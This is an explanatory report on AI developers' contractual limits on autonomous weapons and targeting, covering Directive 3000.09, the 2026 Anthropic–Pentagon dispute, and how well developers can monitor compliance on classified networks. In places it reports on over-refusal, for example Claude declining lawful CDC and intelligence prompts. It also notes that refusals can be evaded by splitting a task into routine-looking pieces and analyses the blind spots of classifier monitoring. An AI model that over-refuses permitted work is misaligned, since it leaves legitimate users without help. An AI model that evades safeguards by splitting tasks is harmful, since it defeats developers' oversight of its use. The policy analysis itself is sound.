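# Developers' contract limits on AI for autonomous weapons and targeting, and proposals for joint research on weapons reliability

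## What counts as an autonomous weapon, and which rules already apply?

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that can choose and attack a target without a person making that choice. Navies have used limited versions for decades, mostly to shoot down incoming missiles, and progress in artificial intelligence has widened what such weapons might do. Several companies that build general-purpose AI models now sell them to armed forces, and some attach conditions to the sale, above all that the customer may not use the model in a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself. In 2026 those conditions led to an open conflict between Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, and the US Department of Defense, which wanted its suppliers to accept any use that the law permits. (The department, or the Pentagon, has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025.)

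Much of that conflict turns on where the machine's part in a strike ends and the person's part begins.

### One strike, step by step

Suppose an army wants to destroy a mobile air-defence radar somewhere in a valley. First, a person or a machine searches drone video, satellite images and intercepted signals for an object that might be the radar. The next step is to identify the object, which could be a decoy or a lorry with a dish on its roof. Someone then decides whether to attack, with what and when, given who else is nearby. After the weapon engages the target, the army assesses the result and considers whether to strike again.

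Targeting support is software that finds, ranks or describes possible targets for a human who approves the strike. In the valley, it might flag twelve objects in the video, put the most likely target at the top of a list and draft a description. An officer looks at the list and gives the order, and the weapon used may be an ordinary bomb.

A partially autonomous weapon performs some functions itself, but a human chooses what it attacks. For example, an officer picks a radar as the target, and a missile then steers itself there.

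A commander sends a fully autonomous weapon into a valley to attack radars of a certain type. The weapon searches for one, identifies it and strikes, without any person having looked at that radar beforehand. The commander still makes a decision, but it comes earlier and is more general, covering a type of target, an area and a period of time.

| Step | Targeting support | Partially autonomous weapon | Fully autonomous weapon |
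|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Software searches, often alongside people | People search, with or without software | The weapon searches |
| Identify | Software proposes, a person checks | A person confirms the target | The weapon recognises the target |
| Decide | A person approves the strike | A person selects the target | A person sets area, time and type of target; the weapon picks the target |
| Engage | Any weapon, on a person's order | The weapon steers itself to the selected target | The weapon attacks |
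| Assess | A person, often with software | A person, often with software | A person afterwards, or the weapon if it can strike again |

Armed forces can also combine targeting software with a self-steering missile. The software can pass a target to the missile, so that the only human act left is an approval between the two. Without that approval, the combination does what a fully autonomous weapon does, although neither part would count as one alone.

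### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012, and the department revised it in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The revision was the first major update, according to Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original. The directive binds only the department's people. Other states have their own policies, and international talks have produced no agreed definition of an autonomous weapon.

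The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets" without further input from an operator. The directive includes "operator-supervised" weapons, which a person watches and can stop but which need no further input to attack. People in the field often describe this as a human "on the loop", as opposed to "in the loop", where nothing happens until the human acts.

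The directive's "semi-autonomous" weapon corresponds to the partially autonomous weapon in the table. It may track objects, identify them, point them out to the operator, time the shot and home in, as long as an operator chooses the target. The operator can choose a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a given model. A weapon ordered to hit the two radars beside the bridge is therefore semi-autonomous, but it would be autonomous if ordered to hit any radar of that type in the valley.

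The semi-autonomous category depends on what the department intends a weapon to do, which may be less than the weapon can do. Just Security, a law and policy journal, pointed out in July 2026 that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, while the forces that field them treat them as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone". To protect the boundary, the directive forbids commanders of US operations from using or modifying a weapon in a way that would need senior approval until they have that approval. Still, a setting and an order may be all that separates the two categories. If a supplier forbids the use of its software in fully autonomous weapons, a weapon that contains the software could still move into that category without any change to the supplier's code.

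In its best-known phrase, the directive requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a white paper of August 2018, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term and explained that the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. Judgment is also a looser requirement than control. A commander who studies the valley, rules out civilian traffic, chooses the weapon and limits its flight to twenty minutes has exercised judgment over the use of force, even though the weapon selects which radar to attack.

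The flexibility is understandable. A ship under attack by a salvo of missiles has seconds to respond, and requiring a person to approve each shot would disable its defences. But because the department also decides what is appropriate, an outsider can hardly ever show that it has broken the rule. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, called the revised directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security concerns they raise.

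Senior review makes the policy stricter. Before formal development of an autonomous weapon begins, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest US military officer, must approve it. Before the forces field it, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman must give a second approval. Among other things, the reviewers check that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask for new input. They also check that the design accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, that lawyers have reviewed the weapon, and that adequate testing is planned or done. An approved weapon must go through the review again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets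 change substantially.

The Department of Defense exempts four groups of weapons from this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with personnel, or crewed ships and vehicles, against sudden or massed attacks, and that select only materiel (equipment, not people);
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again by selecting only materiel;
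- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel.

A fully autonomous weapon that selects people as its targets fits none of these, so it needs the senior review unless the deputy secretary of defense waives it for urgent military need. Congress has not written its own standard for these weapons into the review, but statutes require the secretary to tell the defense committees about any waiver or change to the directive. The secretary must also report every year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

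The directive sets out a procedure for approving fully autonomous weapons, so it does not ban them. Michael Horowitz, the official whose office handled the 2023 revision, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

The policy also leaves out cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed platforms and anything that is not a weapon system. The last exclusion matters most for companies that sell language models, because the policy may not cover a program that ranks targets on a screen in a headquarters.

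### What changed in 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, it required the secretary to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* described how the once obscure directive had become central to Washington's argument about AI and bombing. The update was still pending in July, and the 90 days ran out in early September. It is unclear whether a new text took effect then, so anyone who applies the 2023 definitions to a weapon today should check for one.

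Outside experts disagreed about how far the revision should go. Just Security's contributor wanted tighter definitions rather than an overhaul, while *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argued for a larger change. It argues that the directive's test concerns what a system does, but people still read it as a test for drones and missiles. Software that merges sensor feeds, assigns targets and decides when to strike also selects and engages targets, so CSIS says the definition should cover any agent that can do this without a human operator, whether it sits in a munition or commands one. This follows the directive's own logic and would close the gap for headquarters software. But CSIS also wants to include any agent whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction, which is much broader than selecting and engaging targets.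 Read loosely, that would cover much ordinary intelligence software, and three senior officials can review only a limited number of systems.

In April 2026, the Joint Staff revised the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, its official procedure for deciding what to fire at, but didn't publish the new version. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the new text describes a shift from systems in which a human initiates actions towards "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. It also says that relying on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for guidelines, but doesn't supply them. When asked about this, a Pentagon official said that the department's AI "technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets".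 The two statements are compatible because the official was describing the present, while the doctrine's chapter is about the future and so is more relevant to a supplier negotiating a multi-year contract.

### What the law of armed conflict asks of any attack

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, applies to every attack, whatever the weapon. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions sets out the law's rules on attacks most fully. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts its basic principles as binding custom. Distinction means that attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian property. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. Precautions require attackers to verify the target as far as feasible, choose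 means and timing that spare civilians, and call off the attack if it turns out to break the other rules. In the valley, the attacker must determine whether the object is the radar (distinction) and whether the expected harm to the bus stopped next to it would be excessive (proportionality). A commander who releases a fully autonomous weapon has to judge proportionality in advance, for a target that nobody has found yet. None of these rules singles out autonomous weapons, and Directive 3000.09 places the duty to follow them on the people who authorise, direct or operate the weapon.

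### Where a language model comes in

The software inside existing weapons is much narrower than the models that Anthropic or OpenAI sell. A typical vision program on a drone has been trained on labelled pictures to identify objects such as tanks and radars. For each camera frame, it outputs a box around an object, a label and a confidence score. A guidance program turns the position of the box into steering commands many times a second. Both programs run on a small onboard chip and need no radio link, which makes them especially useful where the enemy jams signals.

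A large language model works by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text from the text before it. Training on enormous amounts of writing gives it a broad ability to summarise, compare, plan and write code, and many models also accept images. The most capable ones, known as frontier models, run on racks of processors in data centres and often take seconds to answer, so they are poorly suited to the last moments of a missile's flight. They are much better suited to earlier steps, such as reading several hundred reports overnight, or ranking the twelve objects in the valley and drafting options for a strike.

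CSIS similarly distinguishes autonomy on the platform from autonomy in the "orchestration" software that directs many platforms at once. On the platform, target recognition and navigation assistance are already routine in Ukraine. How much further autonomy has gone depends on the definition. CSIS writes that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy, in which a drone plans its own route and chooses how to strike, but a few pages later that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Both statements can be true only if "fully autonomous" is the less demanding standard, as it is in Directive 3000.09, where selecting and engaging a target is enough.

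In the United States, the closest thing to an orchestration layer is the Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir. CSIS describes it as software built for intelligence and targeting, not for running thousands of drones in real time. The Pentagon made it a permanent program in March 2026, and in June it announced a network of AI agents for battle management and targeting. It said human judgment would be at the centre of every targeting decision. A general-purpose model is much more likely to contribute to a strike through software like this than by running on a missile.

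A developer's model can reach the military by several routes. The developer can contract directly with the Pentagon, as Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI did in mid-2025 under agreements worth up to $200 million each. The military can also rent the model from a cloud company, such as Amazon or Microsoft, that hosts it on servers cleared for government data. Or an integrator can build the model into a larger product. In November 2024, for example, Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon Web Services announced that Claude would be available to US defence and intelligence agencies inside Palantir's platform. An analyst who uses Claude this way does so through Palantir's platform and Amazon's servers, so the developer's conditions reach the analyst only if each company in the chain passes them on.

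### Three kinds of limit

Suppose a staff officer wants to connect a language model to a group of armed drones and let it pick the targets. The law of armed conflict forbids indiscriminate attacks, but it does not forbid the connection. Directive 3000.09 would require the senior review, and it has real force inside the department, but the department wrote it and can rewrite it. The Pentagon's six tenets of responsible AI, set out in a 2021 memo, are weaker than a directive. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which reviews federal agencies for Congress. The audit's director said that a memo is "not a department instruction". The office surveyed officials on ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects. Four of the ten said that their project's requirements were not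 aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage.

A contract can also stop the officer if it includes a usage restriction, a term that forbids the customer to use the model for a named purpose. The restriction can forbid uses that the law allows, which is the reason for having one. It binds only those who signed it or accepted it further down the supply chain, and it has an effect only if the developer learns of a breach and is willing to cut off service or sue. The Pentagon's preferred "any lawful use" clause would remove such restrictions and leave the customer bound only by law and its own policy. Neither the law of armed conflict nor Directive 3000.09 bans fully autonomous weapons as a class, so an officer with the right approvals could then go ahead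 with one.

Technical safeguards are limits built into the model or its hosting. The developer trains the model to refuse certain requests, or the host runs a filter that blocks them. These safeguards apply when the model is used, even if nobody has read the contract. But they can act only on the text and images that reach the model, and a request to rank twelve objects by their resemblance to a radar looks the same whether the answer goes to an officer or straight to a drone.

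## What do AI developers' terms forbid armed forces to do?

OpenAI and Meta used to ban military use of their models, and Google promised not to work on weapons. All three have since dropped those rules. The remaining restrictions cover particular uses, so what armed forces may do with the models now depends heavily on how the companies worded them.

### How the general bans disappeared

In 2018 Google was a partner in Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyse drone footage for targeting and was the forerunner of today's Maven Smart System. Fortune (2026) reports that employees protested and several resigned, until management decided not to renew the contract. The protests also led Google to promise, in its AI principles that year, not to pursue technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". It had not made this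 promise to any particular customer and could withdraw it alone, which it did in February 2025.

OpenAI's terms prohibited "military and warfare" use until 2024, according to Biddle (2026) in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. Read literally, that ban covered military logistics as well as weapons. Meta had also kept its Llama models out of military work, but by November 2024 Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all allowed such work and were actively seeking it, according to Fortune (2024).

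The Pentagon's contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI followed in July 2025. The department's digital and AI office, CDAO (2025), said the money would go towards "agentic AI workflows", meaning software that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Biddle, a reporter at The Intercept, later obtained more than 400 pages of the paperwork through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. The companies had agreed to build prototypes for fields including logistics, intelligence and "warfighting".

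Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher, told Biddle that the companies had agreed to build "autonomous systems" for the military long before they began talking about red lines on autonomous weapons. She thinks this casts doubt on the limits. The phrase "autonomous systems" is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it can also cover a program that reorders spare parts, and the Pentagon blacked out much of the paperwork.

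Early in 2026 the Pentagon set out to extend these deals to its classified networks, and it wanted suppliers there to accept any lawful use of their AI. *A Tale of Three Contracts*, by the blogger thezvi, points out that Anthropic's original contract had no such clause and that defence contracts rarely spell one out.

xAI accepted, as Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported on February 23. Three days later Anthropic's chief executive refused: Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, insisted on exceptions for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI signed on February 27 and published excerpts from its contract the next day, in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026).

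Google followed with a classified deal in late April. The public knows its terms only through an anonymous source who spoke to The Information, a technology news site. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* relays the source's account. On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for its classified networks. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) names them as Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which by then included xAI. According to DW, the department described its planned use of the technology as "lawful operational use".

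### The terms side by side

| Developer | Wording on autonomous weapons | Targeting support | Source of the wording | Is the contract public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (last offer, February 2026) | No use in weapons that "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets" | Allowed | Amodei | Only redacted paperwork for the 2025 deal |
| OpenAI (February 2026) | The system "will not be used to independently direct autonomous weapons", but only in cases in which "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" | Allowed, unless the system takes over a decision that those rules reserve for a human | OpenAI | In part: excerpts from the company and redacted documents from the Pentagon |
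| Google (April 2026) | No use for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control" | No separate limit reported | Anonymous source, relayed by Engadget | Classified; redacted paperwork for the 2025 deal |
| xAI, now in SpaceX (February 2026) | No limit known beyond "all lawful use" | No limit known | Axios | Only redacted paperwork for the 2025 deal |
| Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle, Reflection (May 2026) | No limit known beyond "lawful operational use" | No limit known | Pentagon statement, quoted by DW | No |

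### Anthropic: humans out of the loop "entirely"

The second half of Amodei's definition, about selecting and engaging targets, follows Directive 3000.09 almost word for word. The exception does not cover a missile that steers itself to a radar an officer has picked. Amodei calls partially autonomous weapons "vital to the defense of democracy".

Anthropic's terms did not forbid targeting support either, so the military could use Claude for most of the steps in a strike. According to BBC reporting carried in Portuguese by Ubirata Online's *Pentagon encerra uso de ferramentas de IA da Anthropic*, analysts opened satellite images and drone footage in the Maven Smart System and fed the data to language models, which helped identify targets and drafted summaries for senior officers. Claude was deeply integrated into that system. Biddle also cites a Wall Street Journal report from March that US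 Central Command had used Anthropic's models for "target identification" in the bombing of Iran.

"Entirely" is the hardest word in the definition to apply. If a ship's gun shoots down incoming drones by itself while a sailor watches, ready to stop it, the directive classes the gun as autonomous. In Amodei's terms, the gun selects and engages its targets, but the sailor can intervene, so the Pentagon could argue that humans are not *entirely* out of the loop. Anthropic could answer that being in the loop means approving each target, and the published wording supports either reading.

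Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed in March, also calls the forbidden use "lethal autonomous warfare" and says the company has never tested Claude for it. "Lethal" might exclude an attack on an unoccupied radar, while "warfare" might cover headquarters software that assigns targets to a hundred drones, even though such software would not ordinarily count as a weapon.

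It is also unclear how much of the work that precedes a strike the exception covers. Amodei argues that frontier models are not reliable enough to "power" fully autonomous weapons, which suggests he means a model that chooses the target. Axios wrote that Anthropic wanted to block Claude's use for the *development* of such weapons. On that reading, an engineer could not ask Claude to write code for a drone's own, much simpler vision program. The difference is large because writing code is one of the things these models do best.

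The ban on fully autonomous weapons is also provisional. Amodei accepts that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" and bases his objection on the limits of today's models. But he does not say how much better models would have to be for him to drop the objection, which makes it hard for customers to plan around the ban.

The Pentagon rejected these terms. By September it was preparing to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

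### OpenAI: a broad red line and a narrower clause

OpenAI's public red line is at least as broad as Anthropic's and bars any use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". The clause in the contract bars the system only from directing such weapons *independently*, and only where some other rule already requires human control.

Under the second qualification, whether OpenAI's clause applies to a weapon can depend on whether officials have approved it. Suppose two fully autonomous weapons have identical software and both need review under Directive 3000.09, but senior officials have reviewed and approved only one. Department policy already forbids using the unreviewed weapon without an operator who selects the targets, so OpenAI's clause forbids it too. No rule requires a person to select each target for the approved weapon, so the clause does not apply to it. An outright ban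 such as Anthropic's covers both weapons.

A conditional clause of this kind forbids only what law or policy forbids. However, OpenAI could terminate the contract if the department broke its own policy, a right that an internal directive doesn't give a supplier. The clause would also become stricter without renegotiation if Congress banned fully autonomous weapons.

But it would become looser just as easily, and the department writes much of the policy that the clause depends on. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, said the department "can, of course, change its own policies whenever it wants". *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) quotes both Bullock and Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, who also saw little real restriction in the text.

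The condition also makes a breach harder to prove. Under an outright ban, a developer has to show what the weapon did. OpenAI would also have to show that a rule required human control in that case, and its customer wrote the rule and is its main interpreter. The directive requires human judgment rather than control, so a department lawyer could argue that the condition is seldom met.

The word "independently" narrows the clause further. If a model picks targets while an operator watches, the Pentagon could say that the model is not directing the weapon independently, much as it could say under Anthropic's wording that the human is not entirely out of the loop.

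The contract also bars the system from taking over other "high-stakes decisions" if the same rules require a human's approval. A model that ranks twelve possible radars for an officer does not take over the officer's decision, so the clause does not restrict ordinary targeting support.

OpenAI says the contract holds its models to the 2023 policy even if the government later relaxes it. According to the company, this is because the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today". Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security partnerships, wrote that the company intended the contract to refer to the law at the time of signing.

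Howard and Versweyveld conclude that OpenAI's published text does not fix the law at a certain date. They argue that "all lawful purposes" means whatever is lawful when the customer uses the system. In a 1911 case, *Louisville & Nashville Railroad v. Mottley*, a railway had given an injured couple free passes for life, Congress later banned free passes, and the Supreme Court held that the railway no longer had to honour them. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), savings banks had contracts that required them to follow "applicable" regulations, which the Court took to mean the regulations as they changed over time. Parties can fix the law at a certain date with a "freezing clause", which appears mainly in international investment agreements. OpenAI has published no such clause, and Howard and Versweyveld doubt that one would bind the US government anyway.

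Their reading of the contract is more convincing than their precedents. The passage on weapons contains only one date, January 25, 2023, in a sentence about testing that they read as describing the directive without creating a duty. The words "Department policy", on which the ban depends, carry no date. But *Mottley* concerned a law that became stricter and made an old promise illegal. OpenAI's problem would be a policy that becomes looser, and the department could still legally keep a promise to follow the older, stricter one. Such a promise need not restrict Congress either, because the department would only be buying a product with a narrower licence. In *Winstar*, the Court held the government liable for breaking its contracts when the rules changed. OpenAI could probably have obtained some protection by writing the 2023 standard into the clause, but judging by the excerpts, it didn't.

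The question is practical because the directive is now due for review every year, and the policy behind OpenAI's clause may change repeatedly during the contract.

After public criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon amended the agreement's terms on surveillance on March 2 but left the weapons clause unchanged. The new text prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of US persons, including with data that the government buys. Tech Policy Press credited OpenAI for releasing the additional terms and asked for more information about the rest. Besides the weapons clause, OpenAI also relies on other safeguards, chiefly running the models in the cloud under its own safety controls.

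A usage restriction matters more if the model rarely refuses requests. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document under which OpenAI would have tested and refined "Mission Models" for national security, with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the document was a Pentagon draft, that it rejected the wording and that the signed contract does not contain it. The Pentagon says the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI.

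The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, however, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, told the reporters hours later to disregard this, and eventually said it was not final. The classified-network agreement of February 27 has a section with the same heading, but the Pentagon blacked out its text. Until someone releases the final wording, the document is good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted, but not of what OpenAI accepted.

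### Google, xAI and the other suppliers

Google's reported clause covers only autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", so an autonomous weapon with appropriate oversight and control is acceptable. Unlike OpenAI's clause, the reported wording does not depend on another rule, so Google could in theory object to a use that department policy permits. But someone has to decide what is appropriate, and The Information's source said the contract gives Google no veto over how the government uses its models.

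Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, while OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its own. Close to 600 Google employees signed an open letter against the deal, Fortune reported, but this time management went ahead with it.

Axios reported that xAI agreed to "all lawful use", but the text of the clause has not become public. The February amendments to OpenAI's contract contain a section on "System Oversight", which the Pentagon blacked out completely. Biddle found no such section in the documents released so far on xAI or Google.

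Even less is known about the remaining companies on the May list. In July, Senator Warren's office complained in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the department had released "no meaningful information about contractual guardrails". Some of these companies mainly supply chips or servers, so the terms that matter may be those of the model's developer.

The Pentagon held a contest, with a $100 million prize, for software that would let people command a swarm of autonomous drones by voice. Google withdrew in February after an internal ethics review, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Tom's Hardware. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that OpenAI took part only to turn spoken commands into digital instructions and stayed out of drone control, weapon integration and target selection. xAI was the only frontier developer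 to enter as a bidder in its own right. Google and OpenAI were more cautious than their later contracts require, but either could decide differently in the next contest.

### A drone that loses its radio link

Suppose an officer picks a mobile radar in a valley, and a drone sets off to destroy it. On the way, jamming cuts the radio link. By the time the drone arrives, the radar has driven off, but two similar vehicles are near a farm. The drone's owners have set it to choose a new target rather than turn back, and an AI developer's model on board makes the choice.

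A drone becomes a fully autonomous weapon when it attacks a vehicle that no person selected, and a weapon meant to do that needs senior approval.

Anthropic's terms forbid the attack, whether or not officials have approved the weapon. The Pentagon could reply that the officer who launched the drone was in the loop. This argument is weak because the officer never saw either vehicle, but the word "entirely" gives it some support.

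OpenAI's clause allows the attack if the weapon has the required approval and forbids it otherwise. The company's red line would rule it out either way. In practice, the contract prevents this version of the case because it covers only models in the cloud, which a jammed drone cannot reach.

Under Google's reported terms, the dispute would be about "appropriate human oversight and control". The department could point to the senior review and the commander's limits on time and area. Google could answer that nobody controls a drone that no signal can reach. I think Google would have the stronger argument if only the text counted, but without a veto it could not stop the flight.

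xAI's known terms require only that the attack be lawful. The commander must have had good grounds to expect that the drone would tell a radar from a farm vehicle and would not cause excessive harm to the people at the farm. Senior approval might not even matter for the contract, because the directive is department policy and not a statute.

The answers change if the model stays at headquarters. Before take-off, it drafts a plan for the drone to attack the command vehicle beside the bridge if the radar has gone. An officer reads and approves the plan. If the drone then loses its link and attacks the command vehicle, a person has chosen the target, and none of the known terms forbids the attack.

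If the fallback is instead "any radar of this type within two kilometres", and a small vision program from another company recognises the radar, the drone is again a fully autonomous weapon, although the developer's model has only drafted an order. OpenAI's clause hardly covers this case, because the model directs nothing after take-off. Anthropic's exception covers it only if drafting the order counts as powering the weapon. An army could therefore use a frontier model to plan such attacks, buy the drone's vision program elsewhere, and reasonably argue that it had kept to all these contracts.

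## Can a developer tell whether its limits are being kept?

To enforce a usage restriction, a developer has to tell the model's users about it, notice when they break it, show that its wording covers what they did, and impose some penalty. With an ordinary commercial customer, most of this happens on the developer's own servers, where software scans prompts and staff can investigate a suspicious account and close it. Classified networks are cut off from the public internet, and the prompts on them may be secret, so a developer sees only what the military lets it see.

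### What Anthropic can see

The lawsuits over Claude have produced the fullest public account of such an arrangement. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, August 2026) describes Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic built for national security customers. The Pentagon has used them through partner companies' platforms since March 2025.

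The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs safeguards that detect and sometimes block harmful activity as it happens, and requires customers to accept a usage policy. The safeguards on Claude Gov are much more limited. A monitor records a risk score for prompts, but it cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot read the scores or the prompts. The court called the usage policy for military work "a purely contractual limit".

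These facts come mostly from Anthropic's own declarations. The company had a motive to understate its access, because the government had accused it of having too much. But the government had a strong reason to contradict the declarations if they were false, and it offered no evidence against them.

If an officer connected Claude Gov to a group of drones and let it choose radar targets in the valley, the risk scores logged on a government server might jump, and someone in the department could notice. Anthropic would have to learn about it from a journalist, a whistleblower or a business partner.

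The log does make an audit possible in principle. A contract could require the department to report how many prompts score above some threshold, or let an auditor with a security clearance read a random sample. OpenAI, whose published terms are the most detailed of any developer's, lists no audit right among its protections. Even a broad right to audit the log would not show whether a person later approved the strike, because the log contains only prompts and the model's responses. To establish that a weapon acted alone, the auditor would also need records from the weapon and the command post, all of which the military holds.

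### The companies in between

The platform partners, such as Palantir, are the ones that accepted Anthropic's usage policy for military work. If an analyst using Palantir's software breaks that policy, Anthropic's most direct complaint may be against Palantir, a partner it depends on for sales. The same is true in the UK, where Palantir is the main route by which Claude reaches the Ministry of Defence, according to Rosen in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*.

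An integrator can also give the developer information that logs don't contain. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said in a court declaration that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. The executive had raised it with a company that supplies the Pentagon with operational software. The record does not show whether the worry was about law, morals or Claude's ability to do the job, and Anthropic later told the department that it had no objection. Michael still listed the questioning among his reasons for calling Anthropic a growing risk. A supplier that can't see prompts has little choice but to ask how its model is being used, and other suppliers will have noticed that Michael held Anthropic's questions against it.

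Remedies are also weak. OpenAI could terminate its contract after a breach, but termination is much less effective when a working copy of the model is on government servers. A developer that hosts the model can stop serving it, but otherwise it relies on the customer to stop using it. A lawsuit over a federal contract would come after the strike and usually win money at best, and much of the evidence would be classified.

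### Refusals, and the complaints about them

A model trained to refuse certain requests keeps that training wherever it runs, including on networks the developer can't see. The developer can test the finished model to measure how often it refuses the requests on a test list, but can't tell from this what users will do with the answers it does give. A user may also get around a refusal by splitting one suspicious task into several that look routine.

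Refusals also affect lawful work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude declined some of its prompts, presumably because questions about dangerous diseases can look like they come from someone who wants to spread them. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that the agency suspected malice or even carelessness.

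The military's complaints are harder to verify. PJ Media, an opinion site, reports that the record in a second case, before the federal appeals court in Washington, describes Claude refusing requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence. The article contradicts itself on which judge wrote the majority opinion, so its other details may be unreliable. The complaint is still plausible, because a model trained to be cautious about violence and leaked secrets will tend to refuse routine intelligence work.

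Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the Washington case, says that the company trained its Claude Gov models to handle classified material that the standard versions may refuse. The public accounts don't show Claude Gov refusing any lawful military task.

It is mostly unknown what Claude Gov would still refuse to do. Anthropic publishes a "constitution" that describes the values it wants Claude to have, but says in it that some specialised models don't fully fit it. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) concludes that the constitution does not govern the military versions and that the real constraints were contractual. The first claim is slightly too strong, since Anthropic said only that military models "wouldn't necessarily" be trained on the same text. The second is consistent with Anthropic's statement to the courts that it cannot enforce its usage policy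 by technical means. The company probably would not have said this if Claude Gov reliably refused to select targets for a drone.

### Filters, hosting and people on site

OpenAI says its cloud hosting and safety programs let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. It says other labs have reduced their guardrails and relied on usage policies instead, a description that fits Claude Gov fairly well.

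Verification depends largely on classifiers, programs that read requests or answers and estimate whether they belong to a forbidden category. Even a fairly accurate classifier can burden reviewers with false alarms. Suppose users send a million requests a day and ten of them break the rules. A classifier that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest produces about 10,000 false alarms a day. Reviewers with clearances would have to read more than a thousand harmless requests for every breach it caught. Raising the threshold for an alarm would reduce the number of false alarms, but the classifier would miss more breaches.

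A filter works better if it also checks the traffic around a request. If requests arrive every two seconds through the night and each answer is only a set of coordinates, probably no officer is reading the answers as they come in. This pattern is decent evidence of automation, but not of an autonomous weapon, because the coordinates could be going into a queue that an officer reviews in the morning.

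Cloud-only hosting is a cruder safeguard but in some ways a firmer one, because a model that never leaves the data centre can't run on a drone, whatever prompt it is given. OpenAI goes further and argues that its contract cannot permit fully autonomous weapons because these would need the model on board. That is true of a drone that has lost its radio link, but a drone with a working link can receive its target from a model in a data centre a thousand kilometres away. A delay of several seconds hardly matters if the drone is still ten minutes from its target. Under Directive 3000.09, what matters is whether a person selected the target, wherever the computer is, so a drone directed this way could still be a fully autonomous weapon.

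Engineers with security clearances can notice things that software misses, such as a missing approval step in a system diagram or a proposal in a meeting to remove one. OpenAI says that such engineers will help the government and that cleared safety researchers will be "in the loop", but it doesn't explain what they may inspect or whom they may tell. An engineer who discovers a breach in a classified program can't simply describe it to an uncleared manager or the press. Anthropic says that its own cleared staff get access to a deployed model only from the department, for the department's purposes and under its oversight. The company wrote this to show that its engineers could not sabotage anything, but the same terms would also make them poor inspectors.

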